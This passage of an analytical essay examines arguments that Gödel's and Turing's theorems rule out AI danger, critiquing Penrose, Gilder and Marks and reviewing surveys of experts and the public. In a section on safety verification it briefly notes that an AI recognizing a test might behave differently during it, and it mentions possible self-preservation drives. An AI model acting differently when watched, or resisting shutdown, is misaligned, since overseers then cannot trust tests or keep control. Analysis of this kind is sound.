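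His strongest point is about testing. If a checker looks only at how a system behaves on a finite list of inputs fixed in advance, someone can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all the others. He then says that every checker that finishes its work has this limit, which is false for a checker that can read the code. For example, if a program doubles a whole number and outputs the result, a checker can tell from the code that the output will never be odd, whatever the input. The paper itself says that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

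### Proving things about one program

A theorem about all programs does not rule out particular programs that are easy to check. Programmers can avoid constructions that make proofs difficult. For example, a program always halts if it never calls itself and each of its loops has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Programmers can also write the proof along with the program, so they never have to analyze arbitrary code. If one design is too hard to verify, they can choose another.

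Large language models are not built this way. Their behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, and no one has a precise definition of "safe" that covers everything such a model might write. Panigrahy and Sharan note that safety can be hard to specify formally for complex tasks. These are better reasons than Rice's theorem to doubt that anyone will soon prove a language model safe, and the lack of a definition does not depend on the theorem.

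Developers can still prove some properties of the software around a model. For example, a small program could sit between the model and the dam's controls and pass on only commands from a permitted list. Developers could then prove that the model's software never sends the floodgate command. The proof would not rule out the model persuading an employee to open the floodgates by hand.

Tests can provide strong evidence of safety where there is no proof. If a system failed in at least one in 1,000 of the situations it met, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing 4,600 tests chosen at random from those situations. For a catastrophe that would occur once in a billion uses, the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests. These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. An AI that could recognize a test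 might behave differently during it.

The theorems do rule out a tool that a regulator might want, one that accepts any AI system and always returns the correct verdict on its safety. More computing power would not make such a tool possible. A regulator can instead require developers to supply evidence about each system, and withhold approval when the answer is "don't know". Some safe systems would then fail to get approval, and their developers would have to redesign them to make them easier to check.

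## Who uses incompleteness to dismiss AI risk?

Writers who cite Gödel's theorem against fears of AI rely on it to different degrees. The American author George Gilder uses it as a premise to argue that a machine takeover is impossible. The engineer Robert J. Marks uses it mostly as an example of a limit on computers, and bases his conclusion about takeover on claims about creativity. Penrose, whom Marks names as a major influence, uses it to support a claim about consciousness.

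### Penrose on today's AI

Penrose applied his argument to current AI systems in a 2025 interview, which Kevin Okemwa covered in Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"*. Penrose predicted, based on Gödel's theorem, that AI will not become conscious. He also objected to the name "artificial intelligence" because he thinks intelligence requires consciousness.

Penrose added that the machines will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". "They" may refer to the designers, who on his theory would have to build devices that use undiscovered physics. In the headline, the remark became a claim that AI would be conscious once it developed its own ideas. Penrose can hardly have meant that, because he holds that no computation produces awareness, however inventive its results.

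None of Penrose's remarks that Okemwa reports is about danger. Readers could easily think otherwise, because Okemwa introduces Penrose with "However" right after discussing the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability that AI will end humanity at 99.999999%. The two men's claims don't conflict, since an unconscious system might also end humanity. Okemwa doesn't say that Penrose has refuted Yampolskiy, and goes on to ask what would happen if safeguards failed.

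Okemwa asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to explain Gödel's theorem and printed the answer in the article. Copilot answered that however many rules you write down, they will leave some mathematical truths unproved, which is roughly right. It also compared the theorem, less accurately, to the impossibility of explaining every word in a dictionary using only words from that dictionary, which is a problem about circular definitions. The article also says that the human mind has access to a higher form of reasoning, but it gives no argument for this, the step that critics of Lucas and Penrose dispute.

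### Gilder's external programmer

Gilder, an investor and writer on economics, attacks belief in a singularity in *Gaming AI* (2020). A review from the Independent Institute (2021) describes the singularity as the supposed point at which human history ends and self-replicating machines race toward "godlike supremacy". According to the review, Gilder considers artificial general intelligence impossible, not just infeasible.

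He has several reasons, and Investing by the Books' *Gilder, George*, another review, outlines the one that comes from logic.

1. Gödel's theorem shows that full knowledge is impossible.
2. Turing built on this to show that a system cannot provide its own axioms.
3. Every system therefore needs a programmer outside it, which Turing called an oracle.
4. Computer logic cannot escape the self-referring loops in its own code.

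According to the reviewer, Gilder rejects on these grounds both the forecast that a friendly AI will look after us and the forecast that creating AI will be the last thing humanity ever does. This argument uses Gödel directly against AI risk, but none of its four steps holds up as the reviewer states it.

Gödel's theorem is about what particular systems can prove, not knowledge in general. If full knowledge is impossible, it is presumably impossible for people too. A machine also would not need full knowledge to overpower anyone.

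Turing did not prove the second step. A formal system proves each of its axioms in one line. Although the system does not choose its axioms, a computer program can, as Hartley Rogers's imagined machine does.

The third step is wrong to equate programmers with oracles. Turing introduced oracles in 1939 to study what a machine could compute if it could look up answers that no program can work out. A programmer writes a finite list of instructions, which the computer can then run without help. Nobody has shown that programmers can answer every halting question, and a program can write another program, so it does not follow that computers will always depend on people.

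A program that prints the theorems of a consistent system does not get stuck in a loop on the system's Gödel sentence, because that sentence is not a theorem and the program never reaches it. Turing's construction produces a question on which a checking program runs forever, but an engineer can give the program a time limit.

Gilder also gives reasons that do not depend on Gödel's theorems. Mind Matters' *George Gilder* describes some of the six assumptions that he attributes to believers in the singularity, including that the brain is a computer and that there are reliable links between "computational symbols, and their objects", as between a map and the land it depicts. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, he compares Google's leaders to Karl Marx, who thought the industrial revolution had solved the problem of production for good. Gilder says Google makes the same mistake about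 AI when it imagines machines that eclipse human minds. This is a criticism of an economic forecast, and whether machines can surpass us does not settle whether it is correct.

### Marks and the two lists

Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas and a former editor-in-chief of a leading journal on neural networks. In a letter offering lectures to a professional society, Marks (2026) writes that his arguments echo Penrose's and that *The Emperor's New Mind* influenced him greatly. The fullest version of his argument is in *Non-Computable You* (Marks 2022), a book for general readers, and runs roughly as follows.

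1. Computers can only carry out algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures. This will be true of future computers too, because a Turing machine can do anything they can do, though more slowly.
2. Some tasks are non-algorithmic. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will stop.
3. Creativity is non-algorithmic.
4. AI could become superintelligent only by writing better and better AI, and that would take creativity.
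5. So superintelligent AI is impossible, and we will not become its pets or its slaves.

The first two steps are sound. Marks illustrates the second well with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test the even numbers one by one and stop if it finds an exception. Anyone who could tell whether that program ever stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

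But the halting problem is no evidence that people surpass computers. Marks himself writes that it looks to be "beyond the ability of both man and machine". The same goes for his other mathematical examples. No program can always tell whether a given program is the shortest one that does its job. Nor can any program compute Chaitin's number. If we knew enough of its digits, we could settle Goldbach's conjecture and many others, but Marks calls the number provably unknowable, for us as well as for computers.

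Marks's examples of what people can do and computers can't include tasting a lemon, feeling pain when a doctor sets a broken wrist, love, understanding and creativity. No theorem shows that any of these is non-algorithmic, and none of them is among the tasks he cites as provably beyond computers. Lucas and Penrose at least tried to find something that people can do and computers provably can't, namely recognizing the truth of a Gödel sentence.

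Marks connects the lists with a definition, writing that "creativity is by definition non-algorithmic, so AI superintelligence is unachievable." Under that definition, no computer is creative, but we no longer know whether people are.

His evidence that they are consists of stories about sudden inspiration. Friedrich Kekulé worked out the structure of benzene after a daydream about a snake eating its own tail. Paul McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and spent a month asking people whether they had heard it before. Penrose had an idea about the physics of collapsing stars while waiting to cross a road. These stories give good reason to think that creative people often don't know where their ideas come from, but that is poor evidence that no algorithm was at work. People can't say how they recognize a face either, and Marks accepts that computers can recognize faces.

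### Surprise without creativity

Marks uses the Lovelace test to decide whether a program is creative. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the test in 2001. A program passes if it does something that neither its programmer nor another expert can explain. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that its programmers had not anticipated. Marks says that AlphaGo did not pass, because its programmers had trained it to play Go, but that it would have passed if, for example, it had beaten every opponent at Parcheesi without being programmed to play it.

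Marks tells a better story from his own research. For the US Office of Naval Research, he and a colleague simulated a room in which "bullies" hunt and kill "dweebs". A program searched thousands of possible rules of behavior for the dweebs to find those that would keep the group alive longest. In the winning strategy, one dweeb led all the bullies around the room in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, another took its place. Nothing in the code explicitly called for sacrifice, and Marks calls the result "a complete surprise".

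In his view this was not creative either, since the program did what it was written to do and picked the best option. We can accept that and still reject step 4. If a search can find a strategy its programmers never thought of without being creative, a search might also find a better design for an AI system without being creative. Someone would have to define and measure "better", but AI companies already do that. Marks needs a meaning of "creativity" that excludes what the dweebs did but includes everything that improving AI requires, and he doesn't show that there is one.

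The story also makes Marks's conclusion less reassuring than he takes it to be. He and his colleague asked only for the group to live a long time, and got a method they had not foreseen and might not have wanted. Many researchers who worry about AI expect this kind of trouble from much more capable systems. They do not need to assume that these systems will depart from their programming.

### What Marks says about the theorems and about danger

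Marks presents Gödel's theorem as showing that "all mathematical systems built on axioms must either be incomplete or inconsistent". This is too strong, because the elementary part of Euclid's geometry, his own main example of an axiomatic system, is both complete and consistent. He also credits Gödel with showing that no algorithm can decide whether any given mathematical statement is valid, which Church and Turing showed in 1936. He describes Rice's theorem as proving that no program can deduce the behavior of another, but it rules out only a method that works for every program.

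These mistakes do little damage to Marks's main argument, which hardly uses the details. The Gödel quotation that opens one of his chapters is more awkward for him. It is a version of Gödel's disjunction: either mathematics exceeds what people can grasp, or human minds surpass machines. Marks defends the second claim in his book, but Gödel knew that his theorem alone does not rule out the first.

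The connection to mathematics is even looser in the 2026 lecture summary, where Marks compares the limits of AI to the impossibility of perpetual motion and of dividing an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with only a compass and straightedge. Pierre Wantzel could prove the angle result in 1837 because the task and the tools are exactly defined, but nobody has defined creativity or understanding that precisely. His proof also applies to anyone who uses those tools, human or not, and a person who makes two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle.

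Marks disagrees with Penrose about what the mind is. Penrose thinks it is physical, so engineers might one day build a device that does what brains do. In his other lecture, Marks argues that the mind is more than the brain, and cites near-death experiences as part of the evidence. If he is right, he has a reason that Penrose lacks to think no physical device could match us, but that reason comes from dualism, not from Gödel's theorems.

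Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster than people could evolve. Marks replies that Hawking was speaking outside his field and that "Penrose dismisses Hawking's fear", but he quotes nothing from Penrose to support this. The Penrose book he discusses in the same passage came out in 1989, 25 years before Hawking's warning. Penrose's argument implies that computers will lack understanding, but it is Marks who concludes from this that Hawking's fear can be dismissed.

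Marks thinks AI can be dangerous. His chapter on ethics discusses fatal accidents with self-driving cars, swarms of killer drones, and a case in which Amazon's assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a penny to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. He warns that the number of situations designers must anticipate grows exponentially as a system's goals become broader. He rules out a takeover by superintelligent AI, but his skepticism is narrower than the book's slogans suggest. His warning about broad goals applies especially to the general-purpose systems that came after the book.

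### The Discovery Institute

Gilder and Marks are not independent voices, since both have ties to the Discovery Institute. Gilder co-founded it, according to the Claremont Review of Books' *George Gilder*. The institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of design and that unguided evolution cannot account for them. Its press published *Non-Computable You*. Marks directs its Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which runs the news site Mind Matters, and he interviewed Gilder there about *Gaming AI*. In October 2024 the two sat on a panel called "It's Just an Apparition: Unmasking AI Hype".

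The institute's interest goes beyond computers. Marks has written a book on evolution with William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the two have argued that a successful search depends on information that someone put into it. Marks makes a similar argument about AI when he credits the programmer with everything a program finds. *Non-Computable You* also has a chapter on the "AI church", which portrays belief in superintelligence as a substitute for faith in God. None of this makes the argument wrong. Penrose reached a similar conclusion about computers without any religious premise, and the objections to Marks do not depend on his religion.

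Mind Matters has published several versions of the argument. In one transcript (Mind Matters, 2022), Marks credits Penrose with the point that there are things computers will never do. To the question about future computers, he replies that "computable" means computable. To promote the book, Mind Matters (2022) published a long list of traits he considers out of reach for computers, from compassion and grief to hope and faith. Most of these are feelings, and an AI system could cause a disaster without any of them.

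Mind Matters drew the conclusion about risk most openly in *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable* (2018), which cites Penrose and Hameroff. The article says that as long as computers only get faster and gain memory, "there is no reason to worry about a self-aware Skynet", the computer system in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. This argument assumes that Skynet is dangerous because it is self-aware, but in the films people have reason to fear it because it controls nuclear weapons and uses them.

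A later article in Mind Matters (2024) tries to connect the halting problem with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People solved about 85% of the puzzles and the best program solved 30%. The article then asks, "Are you a halting oracle?", and explains that only such an oracle can surpass the limits of the halting problem. But the answer to each puzzle is a finite grid of colored squares, and for any finite set of puzzles there is a program that prints all the right answers, so no score could show that the solver is an oracle. AI systems have also since closed the gap with people.

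### Shorter versions in the press

Shorter articles tend to state the argument's conclusion more strongly. The Federalist's *Why Artificial Intelligence Can Never Outpace Humans* (2023), an article about Marks's book in an American conservative magazine, reports his view that no computer will ever match all human capabilities. It also acknowledges that computers outdo people at many algorithmic tasks. The title is a much stronger claim, because AI could outpace humans without matching all their capabilities.

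A short InternetUA article infers from the halting problem that machines will never be all-powerful, but its argument leaves out people. This limit would not protect us, because people are not all-powerful either, and a machine would only need to be more powerful than we are to endanger us.

Some online writers aim for something closer to a proof. *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues against algorithmic artificial general intelligence, and its references include Gödel, Turing, Rice, Penrose and Immanuel Kant. Its author thanks Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4 for their help and for "their structural obedience to their own symbol sets". The joke treats a language model as a list of theorems, the same mistake Lucas makes in the first step of his argument.

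### Limits that come from complexity

Two well-known books against the prospect of human-level AI can look like incompleteness arguments but rest mainly on other grounds. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson discusses Gödel as part of the history of Turing's ideas. In the late 1930s, Turing distinguished ingenuity from intuition. A machine could replace ingenuity, but Gödel's theorem seemed to show that mathematics also needs intuition. Larson thinks Turing later lost sight of this distinction. But his main argument concerns abduction, or guessing the best explanation of the evidence, as a detective does. He argues that nobody knows how to program it. New methods could change that, and Larson accordingly denies that human-level AI is inevitable without claiming to prove it impossible.

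Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do claim impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (second edition, 2025). Their central argument has three steps.

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce what it does.
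3. So a machine with human-level intelligence is mathematically impossible.

Computability is a background condition of the argument. A computer can run a model only if the model consists of computable functions, so a programmer could not use a description of the brain that wasn't computable. The main obstacle, however, is that complex systems keep changing in ways their past behavior doesn't reveal. The argument doesn't rely on a Gödel sentence or require people to see the truth of anything that machines can't prove.

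Marks has a similar argument, separate from the one about creativity. He calls a process "forecast ergodic" if its past is a usable guide to its future. His examples are electricity demand, which power companies predict with neural networks, and Go, whose rules never change. He says war is not forecast ergodic, because a clever enemy will create situations that nobody has seen before. Marks concludes that AI trained on the past will fail in war, and that an enemy who knows the AI's strategy can exploit it, as General Patton exploited his knowledge of Rommel's.

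This is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to hand a battle over to AI. It gives less support to the claim that machines cannot match people, because Rommel was a person. People also learn from the past and have to improvise when it misleads them. To show that machines can't do the same, one would have to know how people improvise and prove that no program could do anything equivalent.

Another weakness in Landgrebe and Smith's second step is that predicting what a complex system will do is different from having its abilities. Meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain in London a year from today, but their models still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an AI system does not have to predict any particular person's next thought to reason as well as people do. It need not work like a brain either, and the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 did not start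 from a model of the nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no other design could match human reasoning, and the difficulty of modeling brains cannot establish that.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport sets a general standard for claims of this sort in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the "yes" side of a proposed debate book. He takes AI to be the branch of computer science that asks how much of cognition, if any, is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Logicians generally accept such an argument that the halting problem is not computable, but no argument about cognition has won the same acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is "no logical reason" to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

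Rapaport's conclusion is modest, since the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not show that anyone will achieve it. But it is enough to answer Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the impossibility is mathematical. Turing could prove his result because "program" and "halts" have exact definitions, which "human intelligence" lacks. The claim that no computable model could ever capture human intelligence is therefore a hypothesis about brains, which evidence may support or undermine. Rapaport's opponent in the debate is Bringsjord, whose Lovelace test Marks uses, and who praised *Non-Computable You* for its "compelling arguments" that "we are simply non-computable".

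## How much do these arguments weigh with experts and the public?

The best-known surveys of AI researchers do not report any question about whether Gödel's theorems, or any other limit on computation, are a reason to dismiss AI risk. We therefore have to infer the influence of the incompleteness argument from the reasons people give when asked about AI more generally. Those reasons are mostly about timing, control and the weaknesses of current methods. This suggests that the argument persuades few researchers, although all of these surveys could easily have missed a rare view.

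### Why some AI experts are not worried

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, most directly examined the reasons for expert skepticism. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates had put the standard arguments for AI risk to AI experts. Field then rewrote the top nine as statements to agree or disagree with. Of the 1,090 people Field invited, 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academics. Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

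| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
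| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

None of the nine mentions incompleteness or any other limit on what computers could ever do. The closest is the one about existing methods, but low agreement with it does not necessarily indicate support for Lucas and Penrose, because people who doubt today's methods may still expect a different program to succeed. One respondent, for example, wrote that "neural techniques" could never produce AGI, which does not rule out other kinds of program. Conversely, a follower of Lucas could accept that AGI in Field's sense is possible, because Lucas allowed that a machine might do better than a mind in nearly all respects.

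People can also agree with a skeptical statement without dismissing the risk. Since 43% think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must think both.

The sample was small and far from random. Field mostly invited people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in a Cambridge fellowship program. Only about one in ten responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. The fixed list of statements is a bigger problem for our purposes. If 3% of experts relied on Gödel's theorem, a sample of this size would include about three of them, and none of the statements would have matched their argument.

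Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. For example, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

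### Open questions

Gates's interviews left more room for unexpected answers. In early 2022 Gates asked 97 machine-learning researchers whether there would ever be AI systems capable of replacing all current human jobs. Three-quarters said at some point in the conversation that there would. About 22% said it would never happen, most commonly because they could not see current progress leading to it. Further progress could change that judgment, but it could not overturn a theorem such as Gödel's.

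Interviewees who thought Gödel had settled the matter had an obvious chance to say so. A few may have done so without it showing in the results, because the researchers sorted the answers informally and could have put a rare answer in a broader category. The common objections to the idea that highly capable AI would be dangerous took such AI for granted and did not involve limits on machines. Some interviewees said that developers would solve the problem as a normal part of their work, or would test systems before releasing them. Others pointed out that people do not always do what others want either.

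*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample. In mid-2024 the team e-mailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses from people working in more than 90 countries. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers by topic. Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, though another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is therefore incomplete.

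The answers are weak evidence of why the other researchers did not name existential risk. Someone can think extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The question was also about worries, so nobody had a reason to mention an argument for not worrying. A researcher who agreed with Penrose would probably have named hype (5.1%) or the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4%), or said that nothing worried them (1.4%). One researcher in the misunderstanding group answered that people fail to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Penrose might agree, but the answer is about current AI and does not appeal to a theorem.

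Another question in the same survey gives a rough upper limit on how many people think Gödel's theorem rules out AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. People who think the theorem makes AGI impossible should be among the 24%, unless they were unsure what "AGI" meant, which the survey did not define. But the 24% also includes everyone who thinks AGI is possible and that we might fail to build it or decide not to, so the number who think a theorem rules it out must be much smaller.

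The researchers who disagreed that AGI is inevitable were less likely than those who agreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (1% against 5%) and more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). So doubt about AGI goes together with less worry about catastrophe. But we would see the same pattern whatever the source of the doubt, and other evidence suggests that the doubt is about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. All these answers came before AI's mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds about current methods.

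### Probabilities without reasons

The most widely reported figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace led this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%.

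Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey behind these numbers might have been biased toward alarmist views. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are.

Respondents gave probabilities without reasons, so we can't distinguish a researcher who answered "zero" because of Penrose from one who answered "zero" because we can switch the machines off. The median is still informative. At least half of those who answered put the probability at 5% or more, so they cannot believe that a theorem has ruled out such a catastrophe.

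### The arguments that skeptics make

Lists of objections are another source of evidence, because their compilers try to include the objections they often hear. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists 35 objections to worrying about AI, and incompleteness is not among them. The nearest entries are "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious".

Yampolskiy says that most people who make the first of these objections give superintelligence a very small probability, but usually not zero. That fits a hunch about engineering better than belief in a mathematical proof. He replies to the objection about consciousness that the risk does not depend on whether an AI system has experiences. He also answers the objection that AI cannot improve itself because of limits on computation or the complexity of software, saying that such limits would not matter if they were above human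 level.

Turing's mathematical objection, the ancestor of Lucas's argument, appears only in passing, in a list of objections that Turing had already dismissed. Yampolskiy probably knew of the incompleteness argument, because he works on impossibility results himself. It would also have suited his purpose, since he compares skeptics to people who deny climate change and most logicians reject the argument. He most likely left it out because he seldom came across it or thought that "Superintelligence is Impossible" covered it. His list and Field's are not fully independent, because Field used Yampolskiy's categories to group the nine statements, but the statements themselves came from the interviews.

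Individual skeptics give similar reasons. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers to dismiss the danger, has argued that people want resources and influence because evolution gave them those drives, and that nobody has a reason to build them into AI. His argument is about what machines will want, and it allows for machines far more intelligent than people.

Mathematicians know the limiting theorems best, but Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who dismisses fears of extinction from AI, does not base his case on incompleteness. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* calls those fears "widely exaggerated". Klainerman also doubts that the physical processes of the brain can fully explain the mind, so he has no philosophical reason to avoid Lucas and Penrose. He argues instead that nobody has come close to building an AI that keeps improving itself without human direction,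 and he compares the task to creating a living cell from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have failed to do after seventy years of trying. He adds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them, and that machines lack the bodily experience that shapes human thought.

Klainerman mentions Gödel in the main text only in the name of a program, the Darwin Gödel Machine. He explains Church and Turing's theorem about first-order logic to show that a search for a proof may go on forever, but he does not say that people are free of this limit. He comes closest to Lucas when he writes that the human mind can "refuse to get trapped in any finite space" and looks for a way out whenever it notices it is confined. Lucas would have tried to prove this with a Gödel sentence, whereas Klainerman presents it as an observation about creativity. Other mathematicians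 may think differently, but his essay shows that even a skeptic well placed to use the incompleteness argument may see no need for it.

### The argument's standing in philosophy

Philosophers still consider the argument important enough to classify. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 prominent objections to the idea that digital computers could be conscious. They sort the objections by whether they concern what a system can do, the algorithm it uses or its physical material. They also sort them by strength, according to whether they would leave digital consciousness possible, make it difficult to achieve or make it impossible.

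Campero and colleagues put the Gödelian objection first in their list of 14 because they start with objections about what a system can do, not because they find it the most convincing. They place it in the strongest group because it implies that no digital computer could be conscious. They disagree among themselves about the 14 objections, and the paper does not take a side.

To count against machine consciousness, the argument also needs the premise that consciousness requires either the ability to recognize the truth of Gödel sentences or something else that is not computable. The first option is hard to believe, because a mouse can presumably feel pain without that ability, and Penrose takes the second.

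The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which polled a large number of professional philosophers, did not ask about Lucas or Penrose, but it did ask about some related views. About 39% accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, compared with about 3% for the AI systems of the time. The survey also asked about Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. About two-thirds of respondents said that the room does not understand Chinese. So the view that running a program is not enough for understanding is common among philosophers. But Searle's argument does not use Gödel's theorem, and it sets no limit on what a machine can do.

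Few logicians who have studied the incompleteness argument closely support it. Feferman, Shapiro, Lindström and Koellner all concluded that Penrose had not refuted mechanism.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, may have looked at the argument. Its files include a copy of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lucas and Penrose, printed on 1 June 2016. Around that time, Luke Muehlhauser was updating a study of how soon advanced AI might arrive, to inform Open Philanthropy's investigation of the risks. He wrote that the investigation was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it". His study has no evident connection to the printout, and someone may have saved the entry only to support a passing reference. If Open Philanthropy did consider the argument, it still went on to spend heavily on AI safety.

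### Hofstadter's change of mind

People who reject Lucas's argument do not necessarily worry about AI. Hofstadter criticized the argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. In 1981, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed that we would not even believe Whiteley's sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Hofstadter thought a thinking machine was possible in principle, but for decades he expected it to be very far off, and he often criticized existing programs as shallow.

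In a 2023 interview he said that recent progress had undermined these beliefs and that he was terrified AI might soon eclipse humanity. He attributed the change to what the new systems could do, not to a new opinion about Gödel's theorem. For more than forty years he had rejected the incompleteness argument and been calm about AI for other reasons. Many of the researchers in Field's and Gates's samples may also reject the argument and be calm because they think AGI is far away.

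### The public

The public is more worried about AI than AI researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. We might expect the public to be more relaxed if many people had heard and accepted a proof that machines can never match us.

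These polls cover all kinds of harm, and most of the concern is probably not about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average answer of 50.5% when a lay audience was asked about extinction or permanent loss of power before a Harvard event on the subject. But these people had chosen to attend, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

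In 2025 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues published a survey of AI researchers and American adults about AI systems with subjective experience. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that such systems would never exist, compared with 10% for the median researcher. The public is therefore more doubtful than researchers about machine consciousness, but it is also more worried about AI. If doubts about machine minds were an important source of reassurance, we would expect the more doubtful group to be less worried. But this only compares the two groups, and within the public the biggest doubters could still be the least worried.

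Most people probably come across the incompleteness argument in a headline about Penrose or a short article that barely explains the theorem. Others may ask a chatbot, as Okemwa did for his article on Penrose. A chatbot is unlikely to tell them that a catastrophe is impossible. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models from 33 developers about the risk of extinction or a similar loss of power, and the overall estimate was 10%.

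### How large is the influence?

Gates's interviews allow a rough estimate of how many researchers reject human-level AI mainly because of the incompleteness argument. About 22% of the researchers said that AI capable of replacing all human jobs would never exist, mostly because of the state of the field. Suppose that a third of them, or about 7% of the total, thought it was impossible in principle. Their grounds could have included consciousness, the body and the complexity of the brain. If one in five of this smaller group relied mainly on Gödel or Turing, the incompleteness argument would be the main reason for about 1.5% of all the researchers. Both fractions are guesses, and doubling both gives about 6%. The true figure is probably nearer 1.5%, because incompleteness is missing from Field's nine statements and from Yampolskiy's much longer list.

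Even these researchers would not all dismiss AI risk, since some may think a machine can be dangerous without matching people in every respect. The share of the public who could state the argument and rely on it is probably even smaller. More people may believe computers cannot really think partly because a famous physicist says so, but nobody has measured how many do, or whether the belief makes them less afraid of AI.

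A survey designed for the purpose could replace these guesses. It might proceed as follows.

1. Respondents estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and explain in their own words why their estimate is not higher. They do this before seeing any list of reasons, so that the survey does not put the argument into their heads.
2. They rate a list of possible reasons, in random order. One of them is that mathematical theorems show there are things people can do and computers cannot.
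3. Those who accept this reason answer separate questions about whether it means that AI will fall short of people in general, and whether an AI that falls short could still cause a catastrophe.
4. They say how much their estimate would change if they learned that the argument was mistaken. Someone whose estimate would stay the same has other reasons for being calm.

The sample would have to be large, because the view is probably rare. If the true share were 2%, a random sample of 2,000 people would usually give a result between 1.4% and 2.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues got about four usable responses per 100 invitations. At that rate, a sample of 2,000 would require about 47,000 invitations, nearly half the number they sent. Even with a large sample, a low response rate could distort the result if people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to answer.

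An experiment could also test whether the argument changes anyone's mind. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read Lucas's argument alone, the argument with Putnam's objection, or an unrelated text. Field tried a similar experiment with four texts about AI and found no clear effect, but only 87 people reached the final part of that survey, too few to detect a small change. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the argument still reassures people once they learn that it requires them to know that the machine is consistent.
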